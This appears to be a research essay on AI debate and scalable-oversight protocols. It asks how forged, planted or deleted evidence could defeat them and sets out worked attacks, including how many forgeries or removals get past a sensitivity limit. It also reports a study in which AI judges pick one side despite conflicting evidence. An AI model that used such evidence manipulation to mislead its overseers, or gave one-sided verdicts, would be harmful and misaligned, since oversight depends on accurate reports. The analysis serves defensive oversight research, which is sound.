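| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
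| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are unlikely to be due to chance, although Qwen3.5-122B's gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The gains in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. In plain accuracy, the Gemini pair gained 10.8 points, according to a post about the study, *When does debate help a weak judge*.

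Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and failed for the other two, where the judges largely summarised the critic's objections without testing them. The pairs that gained were also the most capable, so with only five pairs it is hard to separate the effect of these conditions from that of general ability.

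Where debate helped, it mainly helped judges catch wrong answers, and the share of these they approved fell by 7 to 10 points. Almost all of this improvement came from the critic's opening statement. In 94% to 99% of cases, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who read the full debate. So for this kind of task, an organiser can skip the rebuttals and ask for an answer and a single critique. That may not hold for disputes over documents, where a debater may need another turn to answer a misleading quotation.

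### What would survive a false source

In most of these experiments, the honest side had something sound to rely on. The table sets out what it was.

| Experiment | What the debaters had | What the judge had | Who chose the evidence | Could it be false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues | The whole story | Arguments and verified quotations | The researchers, from an existing dataset | No, because the story itself determined the right answer |
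| Kenton and colleagues, hidden articles | The whole article | Arguments and verified quotations | The researchers, from existing datasets | The researchers assumed that it was sound |
| Kenton and colleagues, other questions | The question and any image | The same, plus the arguments | The researchers, from existing datasets | There were no source documents to falsify |
| Rahman and colleagues | Accurate web text and misinformation | Arguments, but no sources | The researchers, using Google and GPT-4o | Yes, on the side of the false answer |
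| Carro and colleagues | Their own knowledge | Arguments | Nobody supplied any | There were no documents, but a debater could be mistaken |
| Elasky and colleagues | The problem and the proposed answer | The same, plus the arguments | The researchers, from public test sets | No, because a program checked the answers |

None of these studies falsified the source that the honest debater depended on. What follows is therefore inference.

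The story results would probably carry over worst. Suppose someone rewrites a fraction f of the stories so that the text now supports the wrong answer, and both debaters have only the rewritten version. If the judge goes by the text as often as before, a debate that used to give the right answer 84% of the time will now give the wrong answer 84% of the time on those stories. Overall accuracy is then

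- 0.84(1 − f) + 0.16f = 0.84 − 0.68f for debate
- 0.74(1 − f) + 0.26f = 0.74 − 0.48f for consultancy

If one story in five is false, debate scores 70.4% and consultancy 64.4%, so debate's lead shrinks from 10 points to 6. If half are false, both score 50%. If more than half are false, debate does worse than consultancy because it conveys the text's content better. The calculation assumes that nobody notices the rewriting. A forgery that contradicts itself would do less damage, since a debater could point out the contradiction.

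For the same reason, more persuasive debaters could be harmful rather than helpful on the rewritten stories. Michael and colleagues could hope that better debaters would stop overlooking evidence, the honest debater's most common mistake, but skill wouldn't help a debater quote a passage that someone has removed.

Rahman and colleagues' result is a better guide to planted documents, because their debaters had misinformation to cite. Debate still came out ahead, and I expect some of that advantage to remain in a real pool of documents as long as the honest debater can find accurate ones. The result is much less reassuring about altered or missing documents, because the accurate pages were always available in the study.

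Carro and colleagues' debaters argued without documents, so tampering with a pool of documents would not have affected them. The experiment doesn't test whether a debater would rely on its memory rather than on a page it had just retrieved.

The conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified probably apply to documents too. A judge can check a sum, a date or a contradiction without trusting anyone, so critiques about these should still help. But a critic who has read the same false report as the judge is no better able to tell whether it is true, so the first condition fails.

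In Elasky and Nakasako's earlier debates, the debaters chose their own answers and were sometimes both wrong. When that happened, the judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and reading the debate made this worse. The same could happen with Ann and Ben. If they could choose their own answers and had both read the rewritten council order, both might well tell the judge that Halvern banned lorries because of the noise.

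## Working out how many false search results a proof tolerates

Mathematical proofs are another way to work out how false evidence affects a debate. Researchers have proved that, under certain rules, an honest debater can beat any dishonest opponent before a judge who checks very little. Unlike an experiment, such a proof covers attacks that nobody has tried yet. But it holds only under its assumptions, including one about the evidence.

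### Search results as oracle answers

In theoretical computer science, an oracle is a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses an oracle to represent human judgement and any other outside information an AI receives, such as search results or sensor readings. The debaters and the verifier, the limited party that checks them, can all put yes-or-no questions to the same oracle.

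The theory also assumes that some procedure would settle the dispute if anyone had time to follow it to the end. Alice claims that the procedure ends in "yes", and Bob disputes this. In the simplest version, Alice writes out the result of every step and Bob points to one he thinks is wrong. The verifier checks only that step, which takes the same number of questions to the oracle however long the procedure is. If Alice has cheated, an honest Bob can point to a wrong step, and if she hasn't, the check will show that any step he disputes is correct.

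*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a computation of s steps, the verifier needs to read at most about log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate, or 23 bits for a million steps. The verdict on a very long argument can therefore depend on a single oracle answer.

The 2023 paper illustrates its full protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan:

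1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Drop any study with a clear methodological flaw, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks.
3. Combine the results with a standard statistical model.
4. Look for reasons why the studies differ.

People will disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so Alice has to state probabilities. When she drops a study, she might estimate that 3/4 of human raters would call it flawed. She and Bob then each supply a random number, and the procedure combines the two to record "flawed" with probability 3/4 and "not flawed" otherwise, so neither of them can steer the result alone. If Bob thinks 3/4 is wrong, he can stop the debate there, and raters read the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins. If he never objects,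 the verdict is whatever the procedure produced.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the debater on the correct side wins at least 3/5 of the time by playing honestly, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. An organiser can improve on this by repeating the debate and taking a majority vote. With 101 independent repetitions, the vote would be right about 98% of the time.

### Honest debaters with a false search

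In this proof, the "right" answer is the one the procedure gives with the oracle everybody is using, whether or not that oracle is accurate. The theorem holds for any oracle, so it can cover human judgement, which nobody knows how to write down as a formula, but it also holds for a search engine full of forgeries.

Suppose someone plants an invented trial in which caffeine greatly improved exam results, with a plausible methods section describing random assignment and an eight-week intervention. The search in step 1 returns it to everyone, and Alice includes it because the plan tells her to. If Bob objects that the trial has a clear flaw, the raters read the invented methods section, find nothing wrong and side with Alice. Enough of these trials would lead the procedure to conclude that caffeine works. An honest Alice then defends that conclusion. The theorem guarantees that she will usually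 win, and repeating the debate 101 times makes the wrong verdict more certain.

A debater can even lose for correctly disputing false evidence. Bob might remember from training that no such trial took place, but the protocol settles his objection by querying the same oracle. If developers train debaters with raters who read forged documents, the debaters will learn to predict what the raters conclude from the forgeries.

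A debater who lies about the oracle is a different problem from an oracle that is itself false. In the Halvern dispute, Ben could claim that the council's genuine order blames noise. The judge would look up the order, find that it blames cracks, and rule against him. The proofs handle this kind of lie very well, but they don't help if Ben quotes the rewritten order, because he is then reporting the oracle's answer correctly.

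### What the 2023 proof allows for noise

Even honest oracles are noisy. Raters vary, and small errors can add up over a long procedure. The proof therefore requires the procedure to be K-Lipschitz, which limits how far its output can move when the oracle's answers move. Write O for the oracle in use, O′ for any other oracle, and P for a probability. For every question that the procedure might have to settle,

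|P(yes with O) − P(yes with O′)| < K × D

where D is the largest gap between the two oracles on any single query, measured as the difference in their probabilities of answering yes.

If a procedure with K = 5 accepts a true claim with probability 2/3, and each answer's probability shifts by less than 1/30, the acceptance probability changes by less than 5 × 1/30 = 1/6. It stays above 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2, so running the procedure many times and taking the majority would still give the right answer. The debate theorem requires a little more, because it assumes the procedure accepts true claims with probability above 2/3 and false ones with probability below 1/3.

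This allowance suits a panel of raters who have become slightly more lenient, but it doesn't help against a forged document. If a forgery changes one answer from a certain no to a certain yes, then D = 1, and the condition only requires the acceptance probability to change by less than 5. That bound has no effect, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

An empty bound doesn't mean the verdict will change. For example, a procedure might pick one of 99 studies at random and report whether it supports a claim. Any K above 1 satisfies the condition for this procedure. Reversing one study changes the probability of a "yes" by only 1/99, but the bound still allows any change, because D measures the size of the largest error and doesn't depend on the number of errors.

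Asking the oracle more often doesn't help either. Extra samples average out disagreement between raters, but a search that returns a forged trial will return it every time. The protocol already has the verifier take a very large number of samples to settle an objection. With the paper's constants, K = 5 would require hundreds of millions, though those constants were chosen to make the proof work, and the version checked with the proof software Lean uses different ones.

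Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended by asking whether debate could work with an oracle that is wrong on some subset of queries. They suggested one version of the problem in which the errors fall at random, and a harder one in which they can fall anywhere as long as there aren't too many. The harder version applies to a manipulated pool, because forgers choose which answers to falsify.

### Spot checks and robust computation

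Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, count false answers instead of measuring their size. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever someone changes up to a fraction ε of its oracle answers. If an ε-robust computation uses 1,000 answers and ε is 5%, someone would have to change more than 50 of them to change the output.

Their aim was to do without the second debater. Debate relies on one of the two being truthful and as capable as the other, and Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic. They use a single AI, the prover, which may be dishonest. One of their protocols works like this:

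1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every query to the oracle with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the list, so that it can't alter an entry later without breaking the match.
3. It proves, with a standard cryptographic method, that the claimed output follows from the list.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, asks to see them, and puts the same queries to the oracle.

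If the output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the list must be false. If the verifier makes 2/ε spot checks, the chance that they all miss is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is always below 1/e² (about 13.5%). With ε at 5%, that means 40 checks and at most a 12.9% chance of missing the error. Doubling the checks to 80 reduces the chance to below 2%. The number of checks doesn't grow with the computation, so 40 checks give the same bound for ten million answers as for a thousand.

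Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, found a more efficient way to stop an AI prover from basing its answers on earlier questions. The verifier saves a snapshot of the AI and restores it before each question. This fails if the AI can store information outside the snapshot. They tested the method with a classifier of handwritten digits as the oracle. The largest computation contained about 67 million oracle queries. Across all computation sizes, the verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries, with less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a wrong output.

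The test computations must have been very robust. If each of the 76 queries was an independent spot check, the chance of error could be this small only if roughly 30% of the answers had to be false to make the output wrong. Few literature reviews are likely to tolerate that many false search results.

A verifier without an honest opponent cannot avoid some restriction of this kind. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024), which Chen and colleagues cite, proves this for computations that query a random oracle, whose answers have no pattern, so knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the rest. In general, no verifier can check such a computation with far fewer queries than the computation itself makes. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover at length, and even if the prover has limited computing power.

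An extreme case shows why. Suppose a computation asks 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is even. One false answer reverses the output, and a verifier who checks 100 answers at random has a 90% chance of missing it. Debate avoids this problem because an honest opponent points to the false answer, as does robust computation, because one false answer doesn't change its output. Real search results have patterns, so the impossibility proof doesn't rule out every shortcut for them, but any shortcut would have to exploit those patterns.

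### Sharing the tolerance between forgers and liars

In Chen and colleagues' protocol, the verifier compares the prover's list with the oracle. This catches a prover who misreports a search result, but it can't catch a forged document that the search itself returns, because the same document is on the list. When the oracle is the web, which is one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the protocol shows that the output follows from what is on the web.

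Robustness still gives some protection. If someone has falsified at most a fraction ε of the answers a computation uses, the output is the same as it would have been with true answers. This is the closest these proofs come to a guarantee about a manipulated pool.

False answers from an outside forger and from a dishonest prover count toward the same limit. Suppose a computation with a fixed set of queries can tolerate 16% false answers, and an outsider has already falsified 10%. A dishonest prover then needs to lie about only slightly more than 6% of the answers to change the output. Under the usual formula, the verifier would make 13 spot checks (2 divided by 0.16), but it needs 34 (2 divided by 0.06) to have the same chance of catching the prover. If the outsider has falsified 16% or more, no number of checks will restore the guarantee. The organiser therefore needs to estimate the outside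 falsification before deciding how many checks to make.

Counting false answers can also be misleading when some answers matter far more than others. The caffeine plan starts with a search, and every later step depends on which studies that search returns. If the search counts as one query and is followed by one question about each of 99 studies, a falsified search is only one false answer in 100, but it could determine the entire conclusion. Chen and colleagues' definition accounts for this by requiring later queries to be recalculated after an early answer changes, before the outputs are compared. A plan that relies on one search therefore isn't even 1% robust, however many studies the search finds.

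Chen and colleagues suggest making computations more robust through redundancy, such as asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. If five sources are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them is wrong only about 6% of the time. If all five copied the same page, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Retrieving the same forged trial in five searches gives no protection, and neither do the hundreds of links to one influence operation that Demos found. Whoever designs the searches has to find sources that the same adversary couldn't have reached.

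A different protocol in the paper needs no robustness if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at only a few points, so one check at a random point almost always exposes a false answer. According to the paper, a standard method can convert any database into this form. But the oracle then has to answer at points that don't correspond to any real question, which neither a person nor an ordinary search engine can do. An organiser with a fixed archive could perhaps do it, but the conversion would encode any forged records along with the genuine ones.

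### Arguments that depend on a single study

Two recent debate protocols build a similar restriction into the rules. They deal with obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard ones. One of the pieces is false, and the opponent may know this but be unable to tell which one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) introduces prover-estimator debate, in which Bob can win without finding the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she can't find a mistake in his probabilities, he wins. So when an argument hides a flaw that neither of them can locate, Bob can assign low probabilities to all the subclaims,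 and Alice has no good reply.

Honest arguments must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't have a large effect on the main claim. An early version of the paper defined stability in terms of the wrong probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of its authors later found and corrected the error.

Stability makes the protocol useful, but safety doesn't depend on it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) points out that an unstable question gets no answer, so instability doesn't produce a false one. The paper separately assumes "good human input", which means that people's judgements reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. The protocol can't ensure this. A debate over retrieved documents needs a similar assumption about the documents. Bob might suspect that a study is a forgery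 and give it a low probability, but if the judge later reads it and finds it convincing, Bob loses the debate because he doubted it.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) simplified the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses, or choose one at random to examine further. A human judge decides whether the last subclaim they reach is true.

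Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures how sensitive the conclusion is to changes in the answers. A sensitive block is any group of answers that would change the conclusion if they were all reversed. Each answer gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false and Bob picks an answer with probability proportional to these minimizing weights, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one.

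Suppose, for example, that a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be false, because 66 − 17 = 49 is no longer a majority. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 makes ρ equal to 66/17, or about 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4. Bob has a good chance of catching her by checking only a few of the 66 at random.

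If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one false paper is enough to overturn the claim. Then ρ is 50, and Bob might have to check all 50. If the claim needs all 99 papers to be right, ρ is 99. A limit on ρ rules out such fragile arguments.

When the debate goes through several levels, Bob's chance of ending at a false answer is at least 1/ρ raised to the power of the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/64, and about 190 repetitions would catch a false claim 95% of the time. Checking everything would take 99³, or about 970,000, questions. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement purely as an oracle.

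Their guarantee covers each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees that an honest Bob wins on average over many questions. The difference could matter when someone manipulates evidence, because a protocol can do well on average and still fail on a few questions, and an adversary would try to choose those. But both protocols end with a check against the oracle, so neither can correct a document that the judge wrongly accepts.

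### Forging or removing studies in a pool of 99

Suppose that of 99 genuine studies on a claim, 33 support it and 66 oppose it. Under the organiser's rule, the claim is true if most of the studies support it, so here it is false. The organiser also sets a limit of 4 on ρ. The search returns every study in the pool.

An adversary plants 99 forged studies that support the claim. Now 132 of the 198 studies, or two-thirds, support it. At least 33 of those 132 would have to be false to overturn the majority, so ρ is 132/33 = 4 and the argument passes. Someone who looked only at the numbers would think it reasonably solid.

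Of the 132 supporting studies, 99 are forgeries, so a study that Bob samples at random has a 3/4 probability of being forged. Sampling exposes a forgery only if the judge can recognise it. A judge who could recognise every forgery would find at least one in five independent samples with a probability of 1 − (1/4)⁵, or 99.9%.

A more realistic judge might recognise one forgery in five. Each sample then exposes a forgery with a probability of 3/4 × 1/5 = 0.15, and five samples expose at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. Nineteen samples would raise this to about 95%.

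These figures assume that the judge's chance of recognising each forgery is independent of the others. If one model wrote all 99 in the same style, the judge might recognise either all of them or none. With a one-in-five chance of recognising the style, the probability of exposing a forgery never rises above 20%, however many studies Bob samples. A judge who mistakes one genuine study in 20 for a forgery will also raise at least one false alarm in 23% of five-study samples from an entirely genuine pool, so the organiser should ask for more evidence before throwing out a claim over one suspicious study.

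The adversary could remove 50 of the opposing studies instead of planting anything. Then 33 of the remaining 49 support the claim, again about two-thirds, and ρ is 33/9, or about 3.7. Every study in the pool is genuine, so Bob will find nothing false however often he samples. The judge could read all 49 with perfect accuracy and still reach the wrong verdict. To detect the removal, someone would have to notice that studies that ought to exist are missing.

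The limit on ρ makes these attacks harder. The table shows the fewest studies an adversary must change to win a bare majority, and the fewest it must change to win one and also get past the limit. The number in brackets is how many studies then appear to support the claim.

| Attack | For a bare majority | To pass the limit of 4 | Supporting studies that are then false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering opposing studies to support the claim | 17 (50 of 99) | 33 (66 of 99) | 50% |
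| Planting supporting studies | 34 (67 of 133) | 98 (131 of 197) | 75% |
| Removing opposing studies | 34 (33 of 65) | 50 (33 of 49) | 0% |

The limit nearly doubles the work of altering studies and nearly triples the work of planting them, but adds only about half to the work of removing them. Planted studies are also the easiest to catch by sampling, but with a language model, producing 98 forgeries instead of 34 may take very little extra work. Removing 50 published studies from everywhere a debater could look would be much harder, though deleting them from one organisation's private archive might take a few minutes.

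The honest count also has a tolerance that the organiser can't see. With 66 of 99 studies opposed, up to 16 studies, or about 16% of the retrieved set, could be altered without changing the verdict. After the planting, the false verdict appears to have almost the same margin, since 32 of the 198 answers could change without overturning it, even though 50% of the retrieved set is false. A wide margin is reassuring only if the organiser has independent reason to think that the contamination is smaller than the margin.

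### What the percentage is a share of

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes a way to build that reason into the protocol and is the closest reply so far to the open question from 2023. The organiser assumes that at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong and that nobody knows which. Bob may rewrite any answers he chooses, up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives his best choice of rewrites.

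For example, suppose 45 of 99 studies support a claim, so it should fail, but a forger alters nine others to support it, raising the count to 54. If ε is 10%, Bob may rewrite nine answers, which brings the count back to 45, and the claim fails. He doesn't need to know which studies the forger altered, because he can rewrite any nine answers that support the claim.

The disadvantage is that a true claim with 54 genuine supporters also fails. A comment on UK AISI's research agenda suggests a milder rule: the protocol reports uncertainty whenever an unknown fraction ε of wrong answers could have changed the verdict. That would suit disputes over documents well, since "not enough reliable evidence" is often the correct conclusion.

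Neither rule would have protected the organiser against the 99 forgeries. With ε at 10%, Bob could rewrite 19 of the 198 answers, which leaves 113 supporters, a comfortable majority. The rule protects against the amount of falsification the organiser assumed, and the actual amount was five times that.

It is also hard to say what the 10% should be a share of. UK AISI distinguishes the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters end up asking them. A human judge might be right on 99% of ordinary questions, but could be wrong nearly every time if debaters steer towards the other 1%. Similarly, false documents that make up a tiny share of the search pool can make up a large share of the retrieved set.

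Measuring ε over the whole pool creates the opposite problem for Alice. In a library of a million papers, 10% is 100,000, so Bob could rewrite every study on the topic and she could never win. One reader raised this objection below the post, using an abstract example in which all the answers relevant to one question are a tiny fraction of the total. For disputes over documents, it is more sensible to measure ε over only the answers the argument uses, though this is also the measure an adversary can raise most easily by promoting forgeries.

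Another reader asked how anyone could choose ε when the true answers are unknown. Someone suggested spending more time and expertise on some of the questions and seeing how often the answers change. Failing that, the organiser could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. This second method finds the highest ε at which the system still works, which may be well below the amount of falsification in the pool.

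Documents offer one advantage here, because a checker can sometimes compare them with originals. Suppose an organiser draws 60 documents at random from a large collection of retrieved sets, compares each with a copy from a source the adversary couldn't have reached, and finds no forgery. If 5% or more of the documents in the collection were false, a random sample of 60 would contain no forgeries less than 5% of the time. The organiser then has some basis for setting ε at 5%, at least for altered and planted documents on similar questions. This check can't detect documents that someone removed, because the sample includes only what the search returned.

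## Detecting misleading selection when every document is true

Comparing documents with their originals can expose forgeries, but genuine documents can also mislead if someone chose which ones the judge would see. Economists have studied this problem for decades because sellers often choose which facts to disclose. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model costs less over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer doesn't know what the salesman's other charts show.

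### Why a sceptical judge can force disclosure

Formal treatment of this problem goes back to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). It models a salesman who knows several facts about a product. He can reveal or conceal any of them, or be vague, but he can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law forbids false advertising. The buyer decides how much to buy, and the salesman wants to sell as much as possible.

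Suppose the only fact is a quality grade from 1 to 5, and the buyer thinks each grade is equally likely.

1. If every salesman kept quiet, the buyer would assume a grade of 3, the average. Anyone selling a 4 or a 5 would do better by revealing it.
2. The buyer can work this out, so silence now suggests a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. Anyone selling a 3 will therefore reveal it.
3. Silence now suggests a 1 or a 2, so anyone selling a 2 will reveal it as well.
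4. Only those selling a 1 have no reason to speak, and the buyer takes silence to mean the worst.

Milgrom's general proof uses averages. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will be vague only if this leaves the buyer at least as optimistic as the full facts would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives can't be too optimistic on average. Since vagueness never makes the buyer too pessimistic, no excess pessimism can offset excess optimism, so vagueness never makes the buyer too optimistic either. The buyer therefore buys the same amount as if the salesman had revealed everything.

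A judge in a consultancy could follow the same rule and assume that anything the consultant leaves out is damaging, but the judge would have to know when the consultant is leaving something out. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". If the buyer could not do this, a salesman with bad news could pretend to have no news. Milgrom suggests studying a salesman who has an unknown number of facts, but leaves that problem for later.

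### Three favourable documents out of ten

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the facts. The salesman then shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst one shown.

Suppose each document independently favours a claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. A judge who starts at even odds reads three documents drawn at random, and all three favour the claim. Each one multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, so the odds become (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. The claim is then about 93% likely to be true.

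Now suppose an advocate picked the three from a set of ten. The judge has learned only that at least three of the ten favour the claim. This happens for 99.8% of true claims, but for 61.7% of false ones. The odds are therefore 0.998/0.617, or about 1.6 to 1, and the claim is about 62% likely to be true.

The three documents could be the same in both cases, down to the last word. The judge can only interpret them correctly by knowing how many the advocate had to choose from:

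| Documents the advocate chose from | Probability that the claim is true, after three favourable ones |
|---|---|
| 3 | 93% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 51% |

With 20 documents to choose from, almost any advocate could find three that support their side, so finding them proves almost nothing. On the open web, nobody knows how many documents an advocate could choose from, and the number is often far larger than 20.

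If the judge knows how many documents the advocate can choose from, the judge can simply ask to see more of them. Suppose half of all claims are true, and the judge accepts a claim whenever the advocate can produce three favourable documents out of ten. The judge will be right 69% of the time. If the judge asks for six, accuracy rises to 90%, as high as if the judge read all ten.

### Why two opposed debaters can reveal the truth

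A second advocate can make much of a judge's suspicion unnecessary. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated judge who knows the subject and the advocates' motives may not need competition between advocates to get all the relevant information. Competition is generally not enough for a less sophisticated or less informed judge, but the judge needs less knowledge and sophistication if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed.

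The reasoning is easiest to follow in a debate where Ann and Ben each have all ten documents and can show as many as they like:

1. If Ann shows all ten, the judge will reach whatever verdict the full evidence supports. Ann can therefore always do at least that well.
2. Ben can show all ten too, so he can also do at least that well.
3. Ann's gain is Ben's loss, so neither can do any better.

The judge doesn't have to be suspicious, or even know that there are ten documents. This is a very attractive property for scalable oversight.

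Space limits weaken the argument. If Ann and Ben can show only three documents each, both can find three in about 62% of cases. The judge then sees three documents on each side and has to guess. Overall the judge is right 69% of the time, the same as with a single advocate who must show three. Adding a second debater spreads the mistakes evenly between true and false claims but doesn't reduce their number.

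Better debate rules can reduce wrong verdicts without allowing more facts to be presented. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies a listener who has to decide which side most of five facts support. Both debaters know all five facts and cannot lie, but each can mention only facts that help their own side. There is time for two facts in total. The five facts can fall in 32 ways, and the table shows how many of these lead to a wrong verdict.

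| Rule | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater speaks and wins by showing any two favourable facts | 10 |
| One debater speaks and wins by showing two of facts 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both debaters show one fact at the same time, under the best possible rule | 5 |
| One debater shows a fact and the other replies, under the best possible rule | 3 |

The last rule lets the listener learn from what a debater leaves out. In Glazer and Rubinstein's version, the only reply that defeats fact 1 is fact 2. If Ann opens with fact 1 and Ben doesn't answer with fact 2, the listener can infer that fact 2 also favours Ann.

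Fact 2 defeats fact 1, but fact 3, which is just as important, does not. People seem to have similar intuitions, even though this may seem arbitrary. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels was better. The opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the students could reply with an equally good report on Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% chose Wednesday's.

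### When someone removes documents before either side searches

Suppose that three of the ten documents favour the claim and seven oppose it. A judge who read all ten would put the probability that the claim is true at about 3%. Before the debate, someone deletes five of the opposing documents. Ann and Ben each find the five remaining documents and show the judge all of them. Three favour the claim and two oppose it, so the judge puts the probability at 70%.

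The table lists what the two disclosure arguments assume, and whether each assumption still holds after the deletion.

| Assumption | Needed for a sceptical judge | Needed for opposed debaters | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can falsify a document | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| Showing documents is free and unlimited | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| The judge can weigh the documents shown | Yes | Yes | Holds |
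| The judge knows what the advocates want | Yes | Only that they want opposite verdicts | Holds |
| The judge can tell whether an advocate is holding something back | Yes | No | Holds, and neither of them is |
| The advocates have all the relevant documents | Yes | Yes, and each must have them all | Fails |

Only the last assumption fails, but both arguments depend on it. The judge could ask Ann and Ben whether they have shown everything they found, and both could truthfully say yes. The same thing happened in the earlier example where an adversary removed 50 of 99 studies. Giving each side its own search wouldn't help, because neither search can return a deleted document.

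Suppose the judge learns that there used to be ten documents. The judge still needs to know why the other five are missing. The right figure is 70% if a server failure destroyed them at random, but 3% if someone deleted five opposing documents. A judge who always assumed the worst would be easy to exploit, because Ben could delete some harmless documents and let the suspicion fall on Ann.

Debate rules that treat a debater's silence as evidence are especially vulnerable to deleted documents. Suppose that in Glazer and Rubinstein's game, facts 1 and 3 favour Ann and the other three favour Ben, who should therefore win. If Ann opens with fact 1, Ben replies with fact 2 and wins. But if someone has deleted the document that proves fact 2, Ben has no valid reply and loses, even though the remaining facts are split evenly.

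### Judges who see both sides and pick one

Even if Ann and Ben disclose everything, the judge might mishandle it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave AI judges 150 claims from the AVeriTeC dataset that human annotators had labelled as having conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The judges read the evidence the annotators had collected, which covered both sides. They could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting, or was not enough.

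One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 96%.

Xu's prompt strongly encouraged the judges to use the "conflicting" label. It included guidance on when to use the label, an instruction not to turn a mixed case into a refutation, and three worked examples. Four newer models tested individually still picked a side instead of using that label on 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. With a neutral prompt that described each label in a few words, they picked a side on 59% to 64%.

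The title is slightly misleading here because the judges did the cherry-picking. Nobody hid any documents from them, so the experiment didn't test omission. It came closest to doing so with 35 claims that the annotators had labelled as lacking enough evidence. The models picked a side on 8.6% to 28.6% of them.

The judges often recognised the conflict when Xu asked about it separately. GPT-5.6 Terra had picked a side on 44 conflicting claims, but for 29 of them it identified substantial evidence on both sides and quoted passages from each. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. The other two models failed a validity check that Xu had set in advance. This suggests that some of the problem lies in turning the evidence into a verdict, so giving these judges more documents might not fix it.

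Asking the judges to list the evidence for each side before deciding helped three of the four models, but sometimes caused many new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 17 fewer claims where the evidence conflicted, but wrongly called the evidence conflicting on 11 more claims where it was clear. The open model gpt-oss-120b picked a side on 14 fewer conflicting claims without calling clear evidence conflicting any more often.

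An organiser with a panel of judges could also pay more attention to dissent. In 13 of 27 cases where the original panel wrongly picked a side, one member had declined to and was outvoted. Having the panel answer "conflicting" whenever any member gave that answer reduced these errors from 18.7% of the conflicting claims to 10%, but it also lowered the panel's accuracy on clear claims from 78% to 67%.

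The labels are questionable. Two people independently reviewed 20 of the claims to check whether the evidence left them unresolved. One thought it did for three claims and the other for two, but they didn't pick any of the same claims. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore have been reasonable readings of the evidence. The effect of changing the prompt is more trustworthy than the error rates because it comes from comparing answers to the same claims.

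### Persuasive style in detective stories

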